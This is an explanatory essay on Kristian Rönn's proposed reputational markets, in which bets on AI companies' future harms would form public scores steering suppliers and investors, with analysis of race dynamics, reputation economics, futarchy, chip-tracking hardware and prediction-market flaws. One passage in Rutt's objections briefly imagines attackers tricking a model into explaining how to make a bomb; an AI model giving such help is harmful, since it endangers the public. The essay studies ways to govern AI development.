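# Reputational markets as a way to steer technology companies toward responsible development

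## Why companies race, and when a reputation can hold them back

A reputational market is a proposed institution in which people bet on how much good and how much harm a company will do. The organisers would combine the bets into a public score, which suppliers, investors and customers would use to decide whether to deal with the company. Kristian Rönn, who founded the carbon-accounting company Normative, set out the idea in his 2024 book *The Darwinian Trap*, with developers of artificial intelligence (AI) as a main example. Nobody has built such a market at scale, but people have long bet on future events, rated companies' conduct and published inspection results. Those attempts are the best available evidence on whether such a score could work.

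Reputational markets are meant to ensure that a company that rushes out an unsafe product loses more, because people stop dealing with it, than it gains by being early. Whether that is realistic depends on how strong the incentive to rush is and how much a company loses when others think badly of it.

### The race between two developers

Careful development takes money and time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes it as including testing a system before release, studying its likely social effects, and being willing to delay or abandon a project that is not safe enough. A company that skips some of this work saves money and probably finishes sooner. The first company to market can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and it can hire scarce researchers and buy scarce hardware before its rivals do.

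Take two developers, A and B, with invented figures. Cutting safety work saves a company $50 million. Arriving first is worth $200 million more than a tie, and arriving second $200 million less. Each company that cuts also does $150 million of damage to the other, because its accidents bring stricter rules and nervous customers to the whole industry. (Leave aside for the moment what a company's accidents do to its own name.) Compared with a race in which both take care, the results in millions of dollars are:

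| | B takes care | B cuts safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −350, B: +250 |
| A cuts safety work | A: +250, B: −350 | A: −100, B: −100 |

Whatever B does, A is $250 million better off cutting, and the same goes for B. So both cut, neither gets ahead, and each ends up $100 million worse off than if both had taken care. Economists call this a collective action problem. When companies cut safety, it is usually called a race to the bottom.

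Many industries reward speed without a race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't race to the bottom is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made safety failures expensive for the firm responsible. They also concede that the advantage of being first in AI may be small, since a late entrant can learn from the leader's research and wait until the rules are clearer. If the benefits of entering late are large enough, companies have little reason to race.

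People inside the industry mostly describe strong pressure to race. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs one of those companies, Anthropic, similarly treats limits on the speed of progress as something for companies and governments to arrange together. He did commit Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever its rivals do. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

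Companies can race out of moral conviction or fear, even without greed. According to one former employee's account of Anthropic, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), staff who believe that their company is the most careful one have a moral argument for keeping it ahead, and it then becomes "easier to justify compromising on safety principles". *Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe* (UChicago Harris, 2026) summarises a formal model in which firms may keep racing even when they expect the prize to have negative value, because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part.

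The claim that a company can't slow down alone calls for some caution, because it is convenient for the company's staff to believe. It is also not strictly true. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, put the delay at six weeks or more. A delay of that length would probably shrink a leading developer's lead only slightly, so it is weak evidence on whether any company would give up first place.

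### What a reputation does to the sum

A company's reputation is what others expect it to do, based on what they know of its past conduct. Carl Shapiro's *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) similarly treats a seller's reputation as an expectation of quality. Customers, lenders and job seekers act on these expectations, so a company that cuts safety work risks losing orders, loans and job applications. The table above leaves out this risk.

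To put it back in, let *c* be the money a company saves by cutting safety work and *g* the gain from arriving first. Let *p* be the chance that others notice the cut and trace it to the company, and *L* the future profit that the company then loses. Caution pays when

*p* × *L* > *c* + *g*

In the example, *c* is $50 million and *g* is $200 million. If the chance of discovery is one in five (*p* = 0.2), *L* must exceed $250 million ÷ 0.2 = $1.25 billion. Above that figure, the expected loss exceeds the $250 million advantage of cutting, so each developer does better by taking care, whatever the other does.

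The threshold depends heavily on the gain from arriving first and the chance of discovery. If the gain grows to $1 billion and nothing else changes, *L* must exceed $5.25 billion. If the gain stays at $200 million but the chance of discovery falls to one in twenty, *L* must exceed $5 billion. If both change, *L* must exceed $21 billion.

*L* also has a ceiling, since a company cannot lose more than all its future profit. A start-up that expects $2 billion of future profit and faces a one-in-five chance of discovery has an expected loss of at most $400 million, so its reputation cannot deter it from a shortcut worth more than that. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that a company whose losses are limited to what it can pay can be expected to give too little weight to rare, enormous accidents.

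The inequality describes companies as if they cared only about profit. Askell and colleagues mostly make the same assumption as a worst case, though they call it implausible because companies consist of people, many of whom would rather not hurt anyone. The worst case is also a reasonable test for a reputational market, because the companies that most need restraint are the ones least restrained by conscience.

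### Why firms keep quality up

The inequality has the same form as an older argument about ordinary products. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would keep selling good products when buyers cannot check quality before they pay and no court enforces the firm's promise. They assumed the best case for reputation, in which customers share information freely, so a firm that cheats once loses all its future sales of anything buyers cannot check in advance.

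Even this is not enough under perfect competition, because the price only just covers the cost of making the good product. Future sales then bring no profit, so a firm loses nothing by giving them up, and it cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality. If the price is above cost, however, the firm earns a premium for as long as it stays honest. It will stay honest if the present value of those future premiums exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler liken the premium to "protection money" that customers pay.

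At an interest rate of 5% per round of purchases, their condition implies that the premium keeps a firm honest unless one dishonest round would bring in more than 21 times the profit of an honest one. That is a comfortable margin for most products people buy repeatedly, but the first company to build a far more powerful AI system might gain more than that by cheating.

Shapiro worked out how large the premium has to be, first in a working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980). The price must equal the cost of making the good product plus the interest rate times the amount saved by making the worst product allowed. Suppose the good product costs $100 to make, the worst costs $60, and the interest rate is 5% per period. If buyers notice a drop in quality after one period, a price of $102 is enough to keep the firm making the good product. If they take ten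 periods to notice, Shapiro's equations give a price of about $125. If they instead have a one-in-five chance of noticing in each period, the price is $110. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of a quality that buyers struggle to detect even after purchase.

Under the same formula, regulation can support reputation. If a legal minimum raises the cost of the worst permitted product from $60 to $80, a firm saves half as much by being careless, so the necessary premium also halves. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), adds that the premium repays sellers for what they spent building their reputations.

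Reputation can restrain a company only if the company expects future business that it could lose. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows which sale will be the last, no premium is high enough to prevent cheating. The firm will cheat on the last sale, so customers won't pay for quality then. That makes the sale before it the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. Uncertainty about the end date can prevent this. In AI, Askell and colleagues worry that very fast progress could make the race resemble a game that companies play only once. A developer that expects its next system to put it beyond the reach of competitors and customers has very little *L* left, however good its reputation is today.

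### Customers and strangers

In Klein and Leffler's model, the victims of cheating are customers, and once word spreads, all customers can punish the firm by no longer buying from it. But many of the people an unsafe product can hurt are third parties, who do not deal with the company and so cannot punish it in this way. Those who do deal with it, such as customers, investors, staff and suppliers, are its trading partners. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the people who had bought the cars. They also mention AI software that assesses the risk posed by defendants before trial. Bias in this software is more likely to hurt the defendants than the buyer.

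The same amount of harm can mean a large *L* when it falls on customers and almost none when it falls on strangers. A driver can choose another make next time, but a pedestrian has no purchase to withhold, and future generations cannot penalise anyone. Economists who estimate reputational losses from share prices therefore treat the two kinds of victim separately. The distinction matters a great deal for AI because the accidents people fear most would mainly hit third parties.

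A reputation can hold a company back, then, under four conditions:

- Outsiders can observe the company's conduct. Buyers of AI systems mostly can't. Askell and colleagues compare them to consumers of aviation software, who have no direct way to evaluate its safety, and add that neural networks are hard to interpret even for experts. Buyers could wait and count the failures, but that is a bad plan if an early failure may be irreversible.
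- People can trace the harm to the company that caused it. When they can't, as Klein and Leffler note, the lost sales fall on every firm in the industry, and careful firms pay for careless ones. Declining trust in what people read online is a harm of this type, with too many contributors for anyone to pin it on one developer.
- Someone with power over the company cares. The power may lie in money, labour, parts or permission to operate. Public anger without any of these costs the company little.
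- That party has an alternative. Klein and Leffler's customers simply buy from another seller. If there is only one seller, or if every seller has cut safety work, refusing to buy means going without.

Observation and tracing determine *p*, while the other two conditions determine *L*. Because the inequality multiplies *p* by *L*, reputation has no effect if any one condition fails completely. For example, even a perfectly accurate public score changes nothing if no one who matters to the company acts on it.

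### Acting for strangers, and before the harm

Indirect reciprocity is one reason a supplier or an investor might care about harm to people it has never met. It is cooperation that lasts because people treat others according to how those others have treated third parties. If you watch a neighbour's house and the neighbour watches yours in return, that is direct reciprocity. It is indirect when someone further down the street helps you because they heard about it. Rönn takes the term from Martin Nowak's five rules for the evolution of cooperation and argues that only two of them could support cooperation on a global scale. One relies on a dominant power that punishes those who break the rules, and the other, indirect reciprocity, is decentralised. Among companies, a chip maker might turn away an AI developer that had endangered the public, even though the developer had always paid its bills.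 The chip maker would lose a sale, so it has a selfish reason to refuse only if its own partners would think worse of it for selling.

Indirect reciprocity also relies on news of what a company has already done, which may come too late when the first serious accident could be the worst. A prediction market provides a forecast by letting people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so that the price can be read as a probability. For example, if a contract pays $1 should a particular company's AI system cause an accident costing more than $100 million before the end of next year, a price of 20 cents implies a probability of roughly 20%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 30% expects to make 10 cents on each contract and buys, which pushes the price up, while a trader who thinks it is 5% sells. When the contract ends, somebody has to decide whether the accident happened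 and who gets the money, a step known as settlement. Each price covers one narrow event, so Rönn proposes combining many such forecasts into a single score for each company.

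## A score made of bets: Rönn's 2024 proposal

Rönn considers two routes to global cooperation workable, reputation and a dominant power that punishes rule-breakers. He prefers reputation, partly because he doubts that such a power would arrive in time. States rarely give up power voluntarily, and global institutions such as the United Nations have tended to emerge after disasters. In a 2025 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, he allows one exception, the European Union, whose members gave up some sovereignty in return for access to a large market. The United Nations has no such reward to offer.

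He also fears that an effective world government could end up building a system of mass surveillance if its sole aim were to reduce catastrophic risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once imagined a similar state, as a thought experiment about trade-offs, that prevents catastrophes by making everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones.

Reputation needs no such government, because nobody makes anything complicated alone. Rönn likes the example of a man who spent six months and $1,500 making a chicken sandwich from scratch, including growing the ingredients. An advanced AI model depends on far more people, and some of them are hard to replace. In another interview, Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), Rönn explains that two companies design nearly all the necessary chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them. TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company ASML to print circuits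 onto silicon. Rönn calls such a supplier a governance node, meaning a party whose refusal to cooperate would stop the project. Investors and skilled workers can be governance nodes too.

Jim Rutt, the businessman who interviewed Rönn in 2025, warns against relying too much on such bottlenecks. People built the first atomic bombs in about two years, without computers or modern precision tools. A supplier that could stop a project also still has to know which projects to stop, and the score is supposed to provide that information. Rönn's three principles for building the score are to establish which outcomes people value, predict which actions will bring them about, and give companies a reason to take those actions.

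### Deciding what counts

People who register in the market might first have to fill in a survey about their intrinsic values, meaning the things they want for their own sake. Low carbon emissions are not an intrinsic value, because people want them for their effect on living beings on Earth. Rönn points out that people who cared about emissions as such would also worry about the carbon dioxide on Venus. Asking "why" several times usually leads from a person's first answer to the value behind it.

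Participants would then propose ways to measure their values. Someone who values well-being might suggest asking people to rate their well-being from one to ten, and someone who values freedom might suggest Freedom House's country ratings. Together, the answers give a weighted list of measures. Rönn's separation of values from forecasts comes from futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to vote on goals and let betting markets choose the policies.

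Rönn wants several measures of each value because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to push it up. If reported health were the only measure of well-being, a company could improve its score by getting people to overstate their health. It would struggle to fake life expectancy, disease rates and anonymous mental-health surveys as well. But each extra measure needs its own bets and enough informed people to make them.

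The survey might give little weight to the harms that matter most here. Rönn cites Spencer Greenberg's survey of more than 2,100 people, in which 37% rated personal agency as very important, more than any other value. Only 19% gave high importance to reducing global suffering, which ranked 15th. A market with similar weights might punish an AI company more for restricting its users than for endangering strangers. The weights would also depend on who signs up, and a large company could encourage its whole staff to join.

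### Rönn's sum, and a cleaner one

Once the measures are fixed, people bet on how a named company will affect them. Rönn uses the example of a fictional oil company, BigOil Inc., and asks how much carbon dioxide it will emit in 2025 and how much it will harm people's health. The market produces a probability for each range of outcomes, such as a 5% chance that emissions exceed 5 million tons. Multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results gives the forecast. For BigOil, the forecasts are 0.3 million tons of emissions and 1,053 years of healthy life lost to pollution.

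He then gives 1 million tons of carbon a weight of 5% and 1,000 years of healthy life a weight of 10%, and adds up:

0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.1 = 0.015 + 0.1053 = 0.1203

This sum adds tons to years, which is legitimate only if the weights work as exchange rates, so that losing 1,000 healthy years counts as much as emitting 2 million tons. But Rönn describes the weights as the importance of each component. Saying that health matters twice as much as the climate doesn't specify how many tons are as bad as one lost year of healthy life. If we measured carbon in thousands of tons and kept its 5% weight, the score would rise from 0.12 to about 15, nearly all of it from carbon.

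The sign is also confusing. Both quantities in the sum are harms, so a higher number means a worse company, but everywhere else in the proposal companies lose business for having a low score.

Rönn's fictional AI developer, Irresponsible AI Inc., can serve as an example, with invented figures. One point is one year of healthy life for one person, with benefits counted as positive and harms as negative. Participants have agreed that $100,000 stolen is as bad as one healthy year lost. They bet on three things for the coming year: how much illness the company's medical tools will prevent, how much money criminals will steal with its models, and whether its models will help someone carry out a major attack. Such an attack would kill 5,000 people who each had 40 healthy years left, so it would subtract 200,000 points from the score.

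At first, traders put the chance of an attack at 1%. Then the whole safety team resigns, and reporters find that the company rushed out its latest model without adequate testing (both events come from Rönn). The price of the contract on an attack rises to 4 cents on the dollar.

| Bet | Forecast before | Points before | Forecast after | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness prevented | 6,000 healthy years | +6,000 | 6,000 healthy years | +6,000 |
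| Major attack | 1% chance | −2,000 | 4% chance | −8,000 |
| Money stolen | $100 million | −1,000 | $150 million | −1,500 |
| **Score** | | **+3,000** | | **−3,500** |

The score falls as soon as the news is out, before anyone has been hurt, which is the main attraction of using forecasts.

However, a change of three percentage points in one bet accounts for 6,000 of the 6,500 points lost. The bigger the possible disaster, the more the score depends on small probabilities. If a disaster would kill a billion people with 40 healthy years left each, a one-in-a-million chance of it would subtract 40,000 points, outweighing everything else in the table. The score would then be accurate only if traders could tell a chance of one in a million from one in ten million.

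Adding good and harm together also lets a company make up for danger with usefulness. Irresponsible AI could get back to +3,000 without hiring any safety researchers, by releasing medical tools that prevent another 6,500 years of illness. A company might raise its score by releasing a useful but poorly tested product early. Publishing a separate score for severe harms, which benefits could not offset, would probably discourage rushing better.

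### Getting companies to reveal the facts

Someone has to settle each bet, and often only the company has the necessary facts. Nobody can settle a bet on BigOil's emissions if BigOil never publishes the data needed to estimate them. Rönn suspects that the market could lead to such facts being disclosed.

Participants would vote on which information would most change their predictions. For BigOil, this might be an independently audited emissions report or the capacity of its drilling equipment. If the company publishes the information, its score rises temporarily, by an amount that depends on the number of votes. If the company withholds it, its score drops, and the penalty grows as the settlement date approaches.

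Suppose 60% of the votes at Irresponsible AI go to the results of its tests of whether its AI helps with weapons. A simple version of the rule would multiply a maximum penalty, say 2,000 points, by that share of the votes and by the fraction of the year that has passed. The penalty would be 300 points after three months, 900 after nine and 1,200 at the end of the year.

Whether the company would publish depends on its test results. If publishing would raise the market's estimate of an attack from 1% to 4%, the company would lose 6,000 points, so it would do better to accept the penalty and stay silent. A company with good results would publish them straight away. Traders would presumably notice this and treat silence as bad news, which would give companies some further incentive to publish. But traders couldn't be sure that silence meant bad results, because a careful company might also have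 good reasons for secrecy. For example, detailed results of weapons tests could help an attacker.

The penalty also makes the score harder to interpret. A supplier who sees a low score can't tell whether traders expect harm or the company failed to publish a report. Listing the disclosure penalty separately would solve this.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt suggested using a pair of bets instead, one on how much oil BP will sell in 2030 and the other on whether BP will release good enough data for an adjudicator to settle the first. If it doesn't, traders in the oil bet get their money back. Before then, the price of the disclosure bet gives the public an early warning that BP may not release the data. Rönn replied that the book contains a similar idea, in which the main bet is accompanied by smaller side bets, some about disclosure and others about causation. For instance, a side bet on who supplies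 OpenAI would help establish which other companies share responsibility if one of its models contributes to an attack.

If a company doesn't disclose its figures, refunds keep traders from losing money, but they can also distort the price. Suppose an oil company is equally likely to have high or low emissions and will publish its figures only if they are low. A bet on low emissions then either wins or gets refunded, so traders will pay nearly the full dollar for it. That price makes low emissions look almost certain, though the true chance is one in two. The only sign of the distortion is the price of the disclosure bet, about 50 cents, so the score would have to use both prices.

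All these devices assume that the company minds losing points. Rönn says so himself, and his third principle is supposed to make it true.

### The chain of sanctions

Under Rönn's proposal, trading with a low scorer lowers a company's own score. Rönn gives the example of a company called Irresponsible AI, which the market rates as likely to enable a terrorist attack within a year. If TSMC keeps making chips for Irresponsible AI, TSMC's score drops. ASML, which sells TSMC its machines, would then lower its own score by continuing to deal with TSMC. ASML needs money from large pension funds to develop its next machines, and the funds may not want to invest in a company whose score has fallen. So ASML presses TSMC to drop Irresponsible AI, and TSMC does. Irresponsible AI must then change its ways or lose to competitors that can still buy chips.

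In the story, each company acts because it expects the next one to act. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rönn compares this to nesting dolls. The AI developer cares about its score only if the chip designer does, the chip designer only if the manufacturer does, and so on. If every company is waiting for another to care, none has a reason to start.

Whether a supplier would gain financially by dropping Irresponsible AI as a customer depends on how many of its business partners act on scores. In an invented example, the supplier makes $300 million a year from Irresponsible AI. Keeping this customer would cost it $1 billion a year in lost business if all of its partners acted on scores, and proportionally less if only some did.

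- When nobody acts on scores, refusing the customer costs $300 million and saves nothing, so the supplier keeps selling.
- When everyone does, refusing costs $300 million and saves $1 billion, so the supplier stops.
- The two options cost the same when 30% of its partners act.

If other companies face similar figures, both extremes are stable. Above 30%, each company gains by joining the sanctions, which gives the rest more reason to join. Below 30%, each company does better by ignoring the score, and any sanctions that have begun end. Rönn hopes that a market would eventually settle at the good extreme, where companies assume that a bad score leads to sanctions, just as people assume that others will shun a murderer. But the score doesn't exist yet, so the world starts at the other extreme, where nobody acts on it.

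Getting from one extreme to the other requires an anchor, a party that cares about the score for its own reasons and so gives the others a reason to care. The anchor also has to be big enough to change suppliers' decisions. With the figures above, suppliers would lose $200 million by ignoring an anchor that accounts for 20% of their business, so they would still keep the $300 million customer. If the anchor accounted for 35%, they would lose $350 million and do better to give up the customer.

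Rönn proposes pension funds as the anchor. Those in OECD countries manage $51 trillion, which Rönn estimates to be about half the world's total. They also have an unusually long horizon, since a fund that owes someone a pension in thirty years needs the world to still be functioning then. Rutt thought of consumers as another possible anchor, but he expected finding an anchor to be the hard part.

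That description of the problem seems right to me whichever anchor one picks, because an anchor must be willing to lose money. A pension fund that sells its shares in a profitable but dangerous company gives up the returns alone, while every other fund also benefits from the added safety. Funds therefore face a collective action problem much like the one between AI developers. The record of ESG ratings, the commercial scores of companies' environmental, social and governance performance, is evidence on whether funds have overcome this problem in practice.

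Rönn cites carbon accounting as a precedent for pressure along supply chains. A company that promises net-zero emissions usually has to count its suppliers' emissions, which in Clearer Thinking he puts at 90% of the total on average, so it has to get its suppliers to cut too. Clients of Normative, the company he founded, have invited an average of 19 suppliers each to join its platform since late 2023. This is decent evidence that companies pass requests down a supply chain, but much weaker evidence that they would impose sanctions, because inviting a supplier costs almost nothing and turning away a major customer can cost hundreds of millions.

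Another open question is how much one company's score should affect its partners' scores. Suppose each supplier takes on part of a customer's score, in proportion to that customer's share of its sales. If Irresponsible AI has a score of −3,500 and accounts for 2% of TSMC's sales, TSMC loses 70 points. If TSMC accounts for 30% of ASML's sales, ASML loses 21 points, too few for any pension fund to notice. A fixed penalty for dealing with any low scorer would have more effect further along the supply chain, but a supplier with thousands of customers could then lose more points because of one of them than because of anything it did itself.

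Refusing to supply a company is powerful because the AI supply chain has so few companies. A developer that loses TSMC has almost nowhere else to go. But the same concentration makes refusal expensive for companies further up the chain. If TSMC makes nearly all the advanced chips, ASML has few other buyers for its best machines, so its threat to stop supplying TSMC may not be believable. Countries that lose access can also build their own supply chain. Rönn notes in Clearer Thinking that China is racing to build one because American export controls have cut it off from advanced chips.

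Suppliers would also have to know where their products go. Rönn compares each essential company in the chain to a voter who can stop a dangerous project, but says that using this vote would take far more transparency than supply chains have today. A chip maker that sells through a distributor or to a cloud company may not know who trains models on its chips.

Finally, effective sanctions would interfere with the forecasts they are based on. Suppose the chance of an attack is 4% if Irresponsible AI keeps its chips and 0.5% if it loses them. A price of 4 cents would trigger the sanctions, and the contract would then be worth only half a cent. Traders who expect this won't pay 4 cents, so the price stays low and the sanctions may never start. To avoid this, the market could make the bets conditional on suppliers continuing to trade with the company, and return the stakes if they stop.

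### Rutt's objections

Rutt had followed prediction markets for about twenty years when he interviewed Rönn. He liked the proposal but doubted that anyone could settle a bet on whether OpenAI's models will lead to a terrorist attack. The terms are too vague, so a bet would have to define a terrorist attack, perhaps by setting a minimum number of deaths. Even then, the harm may be hard to attribute, because the attackers might have used a model from Anthropic instead, or OpenAI's model might have played only a tiny part.

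Rönn agreed that this is difficult. He suggested that the police might seize the attackers' computer and find a chat log in which they trick the model into explaining how to make a bomb. He expects people to gradually work out good practices for wording and settling bets. He also noted that ordinary prediction markets have the same problem.

A chat log would prove that the attackers used the model, but not that they needed it, since they might have found the same instructions in a library. The organisers could instead have people bet on, for example, whether a court or an official inquiry will find that a model gave the attackers substantial help. That bet would be easier to settle, but it would measure something slightly different, and inquiries can take years. Organisers of ordinary prediction markets can also avoid the problem by choosing questions with clear answers. Organisers of a reputational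 market have less freedom to do this, because a score that leaves out every harm that is hard to attribute would leave out some of the worst ones.

Rutt's other objection was about the weights. He asked how many points a company should lose for selling face-recognition software to China, compared with running a 1% risk each year of creating an AI that destroys everything in pursuit of a pointless goal. A prediction market can't answer this because it only forecasts what will happen. Somebody has to choose the weights, and Rutt may choose differently from Rönn.

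Rönn offered two methods on The Jim Rutt Show. Participants could state directly how much they value one thing compared with another, or they could rank the outcomes of different bets, and the weights would be worked out from the rankings. Health economists do something similar when they ask people how many years of full health they would give up to cure their blindness. Rönn accepted that the answers would contain contradictions and that, according to social choice theory, no method of combining individual preferences into a group decision is perfect. His remedy was several competing markets. If their scores for a company converged, as bookmakers' odds on a football match do, that would be a sign that the markets were healthy.

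Rutt pointed out that bookmakers agree on odds for a reason that does not apply to scores. Suppose one market charges 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if Arsenal wins, and another charges 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if Arsenal doesn't. Anyone can buy both for 90 cents and be certain of getting $1. People will keep doing so until the gap closes. This arbitrage works because both contracts depend on the same match. Two scores with different weights can differ forever, because no event will show which weights were right.

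Rönn conceded this. He said people's values can't be checked the way the height of the Eiffel Tower can, by looking it up in a book or measuring it, so the market would to some extent have to trust the crowd.

I think Rutt has the better argument, though it only partly weakens the proposal. Arbitrage would still bring the forecasts together, so competing markets should roughly agree that the chance of an attack is 4%, but they would disagree about how that affects the score. In the example above, Irresponsible AI ends up at −3,500 after its safety team resigns. A market whose participants count medical benefits double would put it at +2,500 using the same forecasts. If TSMC follows the second market and ASML the first, TSMC has no reason to drop the customer, while ASML still has reason to think it did something wrong. Sanctions need a shared standard, which has to come from agreement on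 values or from an anchor powerful enough to impose its own.

The same difficulty affects Rönn's case against ESG ratings. Rönn criticises them for using arbitrary weights that vary greatly between agencies, and for rewarding policies and promises over results. A reputational market could well do better at rewarding results, since its bets would be about them. But it would replace the weights of a few agencies with the participants' weights, which may be fairer but would not make different markets agree.

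### Hardware in place of a market

Rönn presents reputational markets as only part of the solution. He also wants investment in defensive technology, such as locks in chips that prevent the training of uncertified models, software for evaluating AI, and tools for tracing essential parts through supply chains. He thinks central and decentralised methods are both necessary, and has worked to support laws and agreements including the EU's AI Act.

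His work has since moved toward hardware. He co-founded Lucid Computing, which incorporated in December 2024, and is now its chief executive. In Clearer Thinking, he describes chips that would block a model's training unless its developer could show that the model would be safe. He calls this unrealistic for now, partly because nobody can say exactly what a large neural network will do. The company therefore began with the easier problem of finding out where chips are.

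The first use is enforcing export controls. The United States could let a data centre in the Gulf buy advanced chips only if the chips can be tracked, and Rönn hopes the technology would then be ready if countries ever agree on global rules. A proposed American law, the Chip Security Act, also aims to tackle chip smuggling, but semiconductor companies seem to dislike it, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

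MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a page from a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a way to use physical limits to locate chips. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a message from a known location within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 kilometres from that location. Lucid contributes to an open standard based on such limits and builds computing clusters that produce cryptographic evidence of how and where an AI job ran.

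Lucid Computing closed a $13 million funding round in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) describes the company's product as a receipt for each job a model does. The receipt identifies the model and the machine and records the results of any policy checks. Such receipts could make a reputational market easier to run by helping to show whether a company is selling the same model it tested, and by giving chip makers more information about where their chips ended up.

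Nexithon Technologies notes that the system can verify only hardware that someone has enrolled in it, so it can't find a secret cluster, and that a model that passes an evaluation may still be unsafe. Receipts also don't give anyone a reason to turn a customer away. Lucid expects regulators to create much of the demand by requiring proof, so for now it relies on the state, which can refuse a licence whatever a company's reputation.

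## Prediction markets: can bets measure a company's future harm?

A reputational score can only be as good as the bets behind it, however suppliers and pension funds use it. People already bet on AI companies, and economists have spent decades studying how well prediction markets forecast and how easily someone can manipulate their prices.

### Hanson's futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a reform of government in which voters would choose the goals and betting markets would choose the means. Democracies often adopt policies that well-informed people already know to be harmful. In *Futarchy*, Hanson doubts that putting those people in charge would help, since they might then serve their own interests.

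Hanson has circulated versions of the full proposal since 2000. The published version, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), discusses thirty-three design issues. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare that officials can calculate after the fact. In BBC Focus (2009), Hanson suggested something like GDP with leisure, health and environmental quality added. Anyone who paid a deposit could propose a policy. Two markets would then open, one for bets on welfare if the country adopts the policy and one for bets on welfare if it doesn't. After the decision, the exchange would cancel all bets in the market whose condition was not met and return the stakes.

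Suppose a contract pays one cent for each point of the welfare index. If it trades at 62 cents in the "adopt" market and 60 cents in the other, traders expect the policy to add two points, so it becomes law.

Rönn keeps Hanson's split between values and forecasts and his idea of settling bets with a measure taken afterwards. He drops the pair of markets, so he loses the gap between their prices, which is supposed to isolate the effect of a policy. Hanson's index covers a whole country, so nobody has to work out who caused a change in it, but Rönn's bets are about what one company causes, which leads to the attribution problem that Rutt raised.

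Hanson bases his case for trusting the bets on their record. Racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racing experts, orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and internal markets at Hewlett Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales. These questions all recur and are soon answered, so traders can learn from their mistakes.

Market prices for serious harm by a named AI company are harder to check, because such harm is rare. Suppose traders pay 1 cent for a contract that pays $1 if a major attack happens, for each of 100 unrelated companies, and no attack happens. The chance of that result is 37% if the true risk is 1% per company, and 13% if it is 2%, so it would hardly show whether the price was right or half what it should have been.

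### What people bet on about AI companies

Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people bet money, Manifold has mostly used a currency of its own, and Metaculus collects forecasts without any trading. On Polymarket alone, people traded about $7 billion in 2024, according to Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*

Most of the interest in AI companies on prediction markets seems to be financial. By early November 2026, traders had traded $319,365 on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, and prices implied a 65.5% chance of a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Polymarket's *Anthropic IPO by __?* takes bets on when the company will sell shares to the public. In another market, on which company will lead in AI, traders strongly favoured Anthropic, according to OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep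 the AI Crown in 2026*. Traders also bet on whether the "AI bubble" will burst by the end of 2026. The price on October 10 implied a 6% chance, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026).

On the same day, traders put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. This is the only one of the five questions related to safety, and it concerns a company decision rather than harm to anyone. Even so, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) treats the odds as a warning to investors in chips and data centres.

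Four of the five questions concern money or rank, one touches on safety, and none is about whether a company's models will hurt people. Five questions are too few to show how common safety questions are across all these sites. But the imbalance is unsurprising, since exchanges depend on trading and most people would rather bet on something that settles soon. A reputational market would need bets on every important harm for every company, including bets that few people find interesting, and somebody would probably have to subsidise them.

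Manifold comes closer to this, because its users write and settle most of the questions. Many of the questions that Rasooly and Rozzi sampled there are about AI and how fast it develops. But these markets are small, with an average of 27 traders when the two economists placed their bets.

### Small chances and tied-up money

A bet ties up money until it settles, which causes particular trouble with unlikely events. Take an event with a true chance of 2% over the next five years. A contract that pays $1 if it does *not* happen is worth 98 cents on average, but only in five years' time. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere will therefore pay at most

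0.98 ÷ 1.04⁵ ≈ $0.81

Buying that contract at 81 cents amounts to selling the opposite one, which pays if the event happens, at 19 cents. The opposite contract could therefore trade as high as 19 cents without anyone profiting from pushing its price down. A supplier who read that price as a 19% probability would overestimate the danger almost tenfold.

The price need not be that high, because somebody has to be willing to pay 19 cents for a contract worth 2 cents. Two traders who both put the probability at 2% would not trade with each other. But some people enjoy long odds, and a rival might be happy to overpay. Hanson himself accepts that betting markets seem to have a long-shot bias when trading is expensive.

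Shorter contracts reduce the error, though perhaps not enough. Irresponsible AI lost its good score when the price of a one-year contract on a major attack rose from 1 cent to 4 cents. If the true chance were 1% and traders could earn the same 4% return elsewhere, they could leave a one-year price as high as about 4.8 cents uncorrected. So the price could already have been 4 cents before the safety team resigned.

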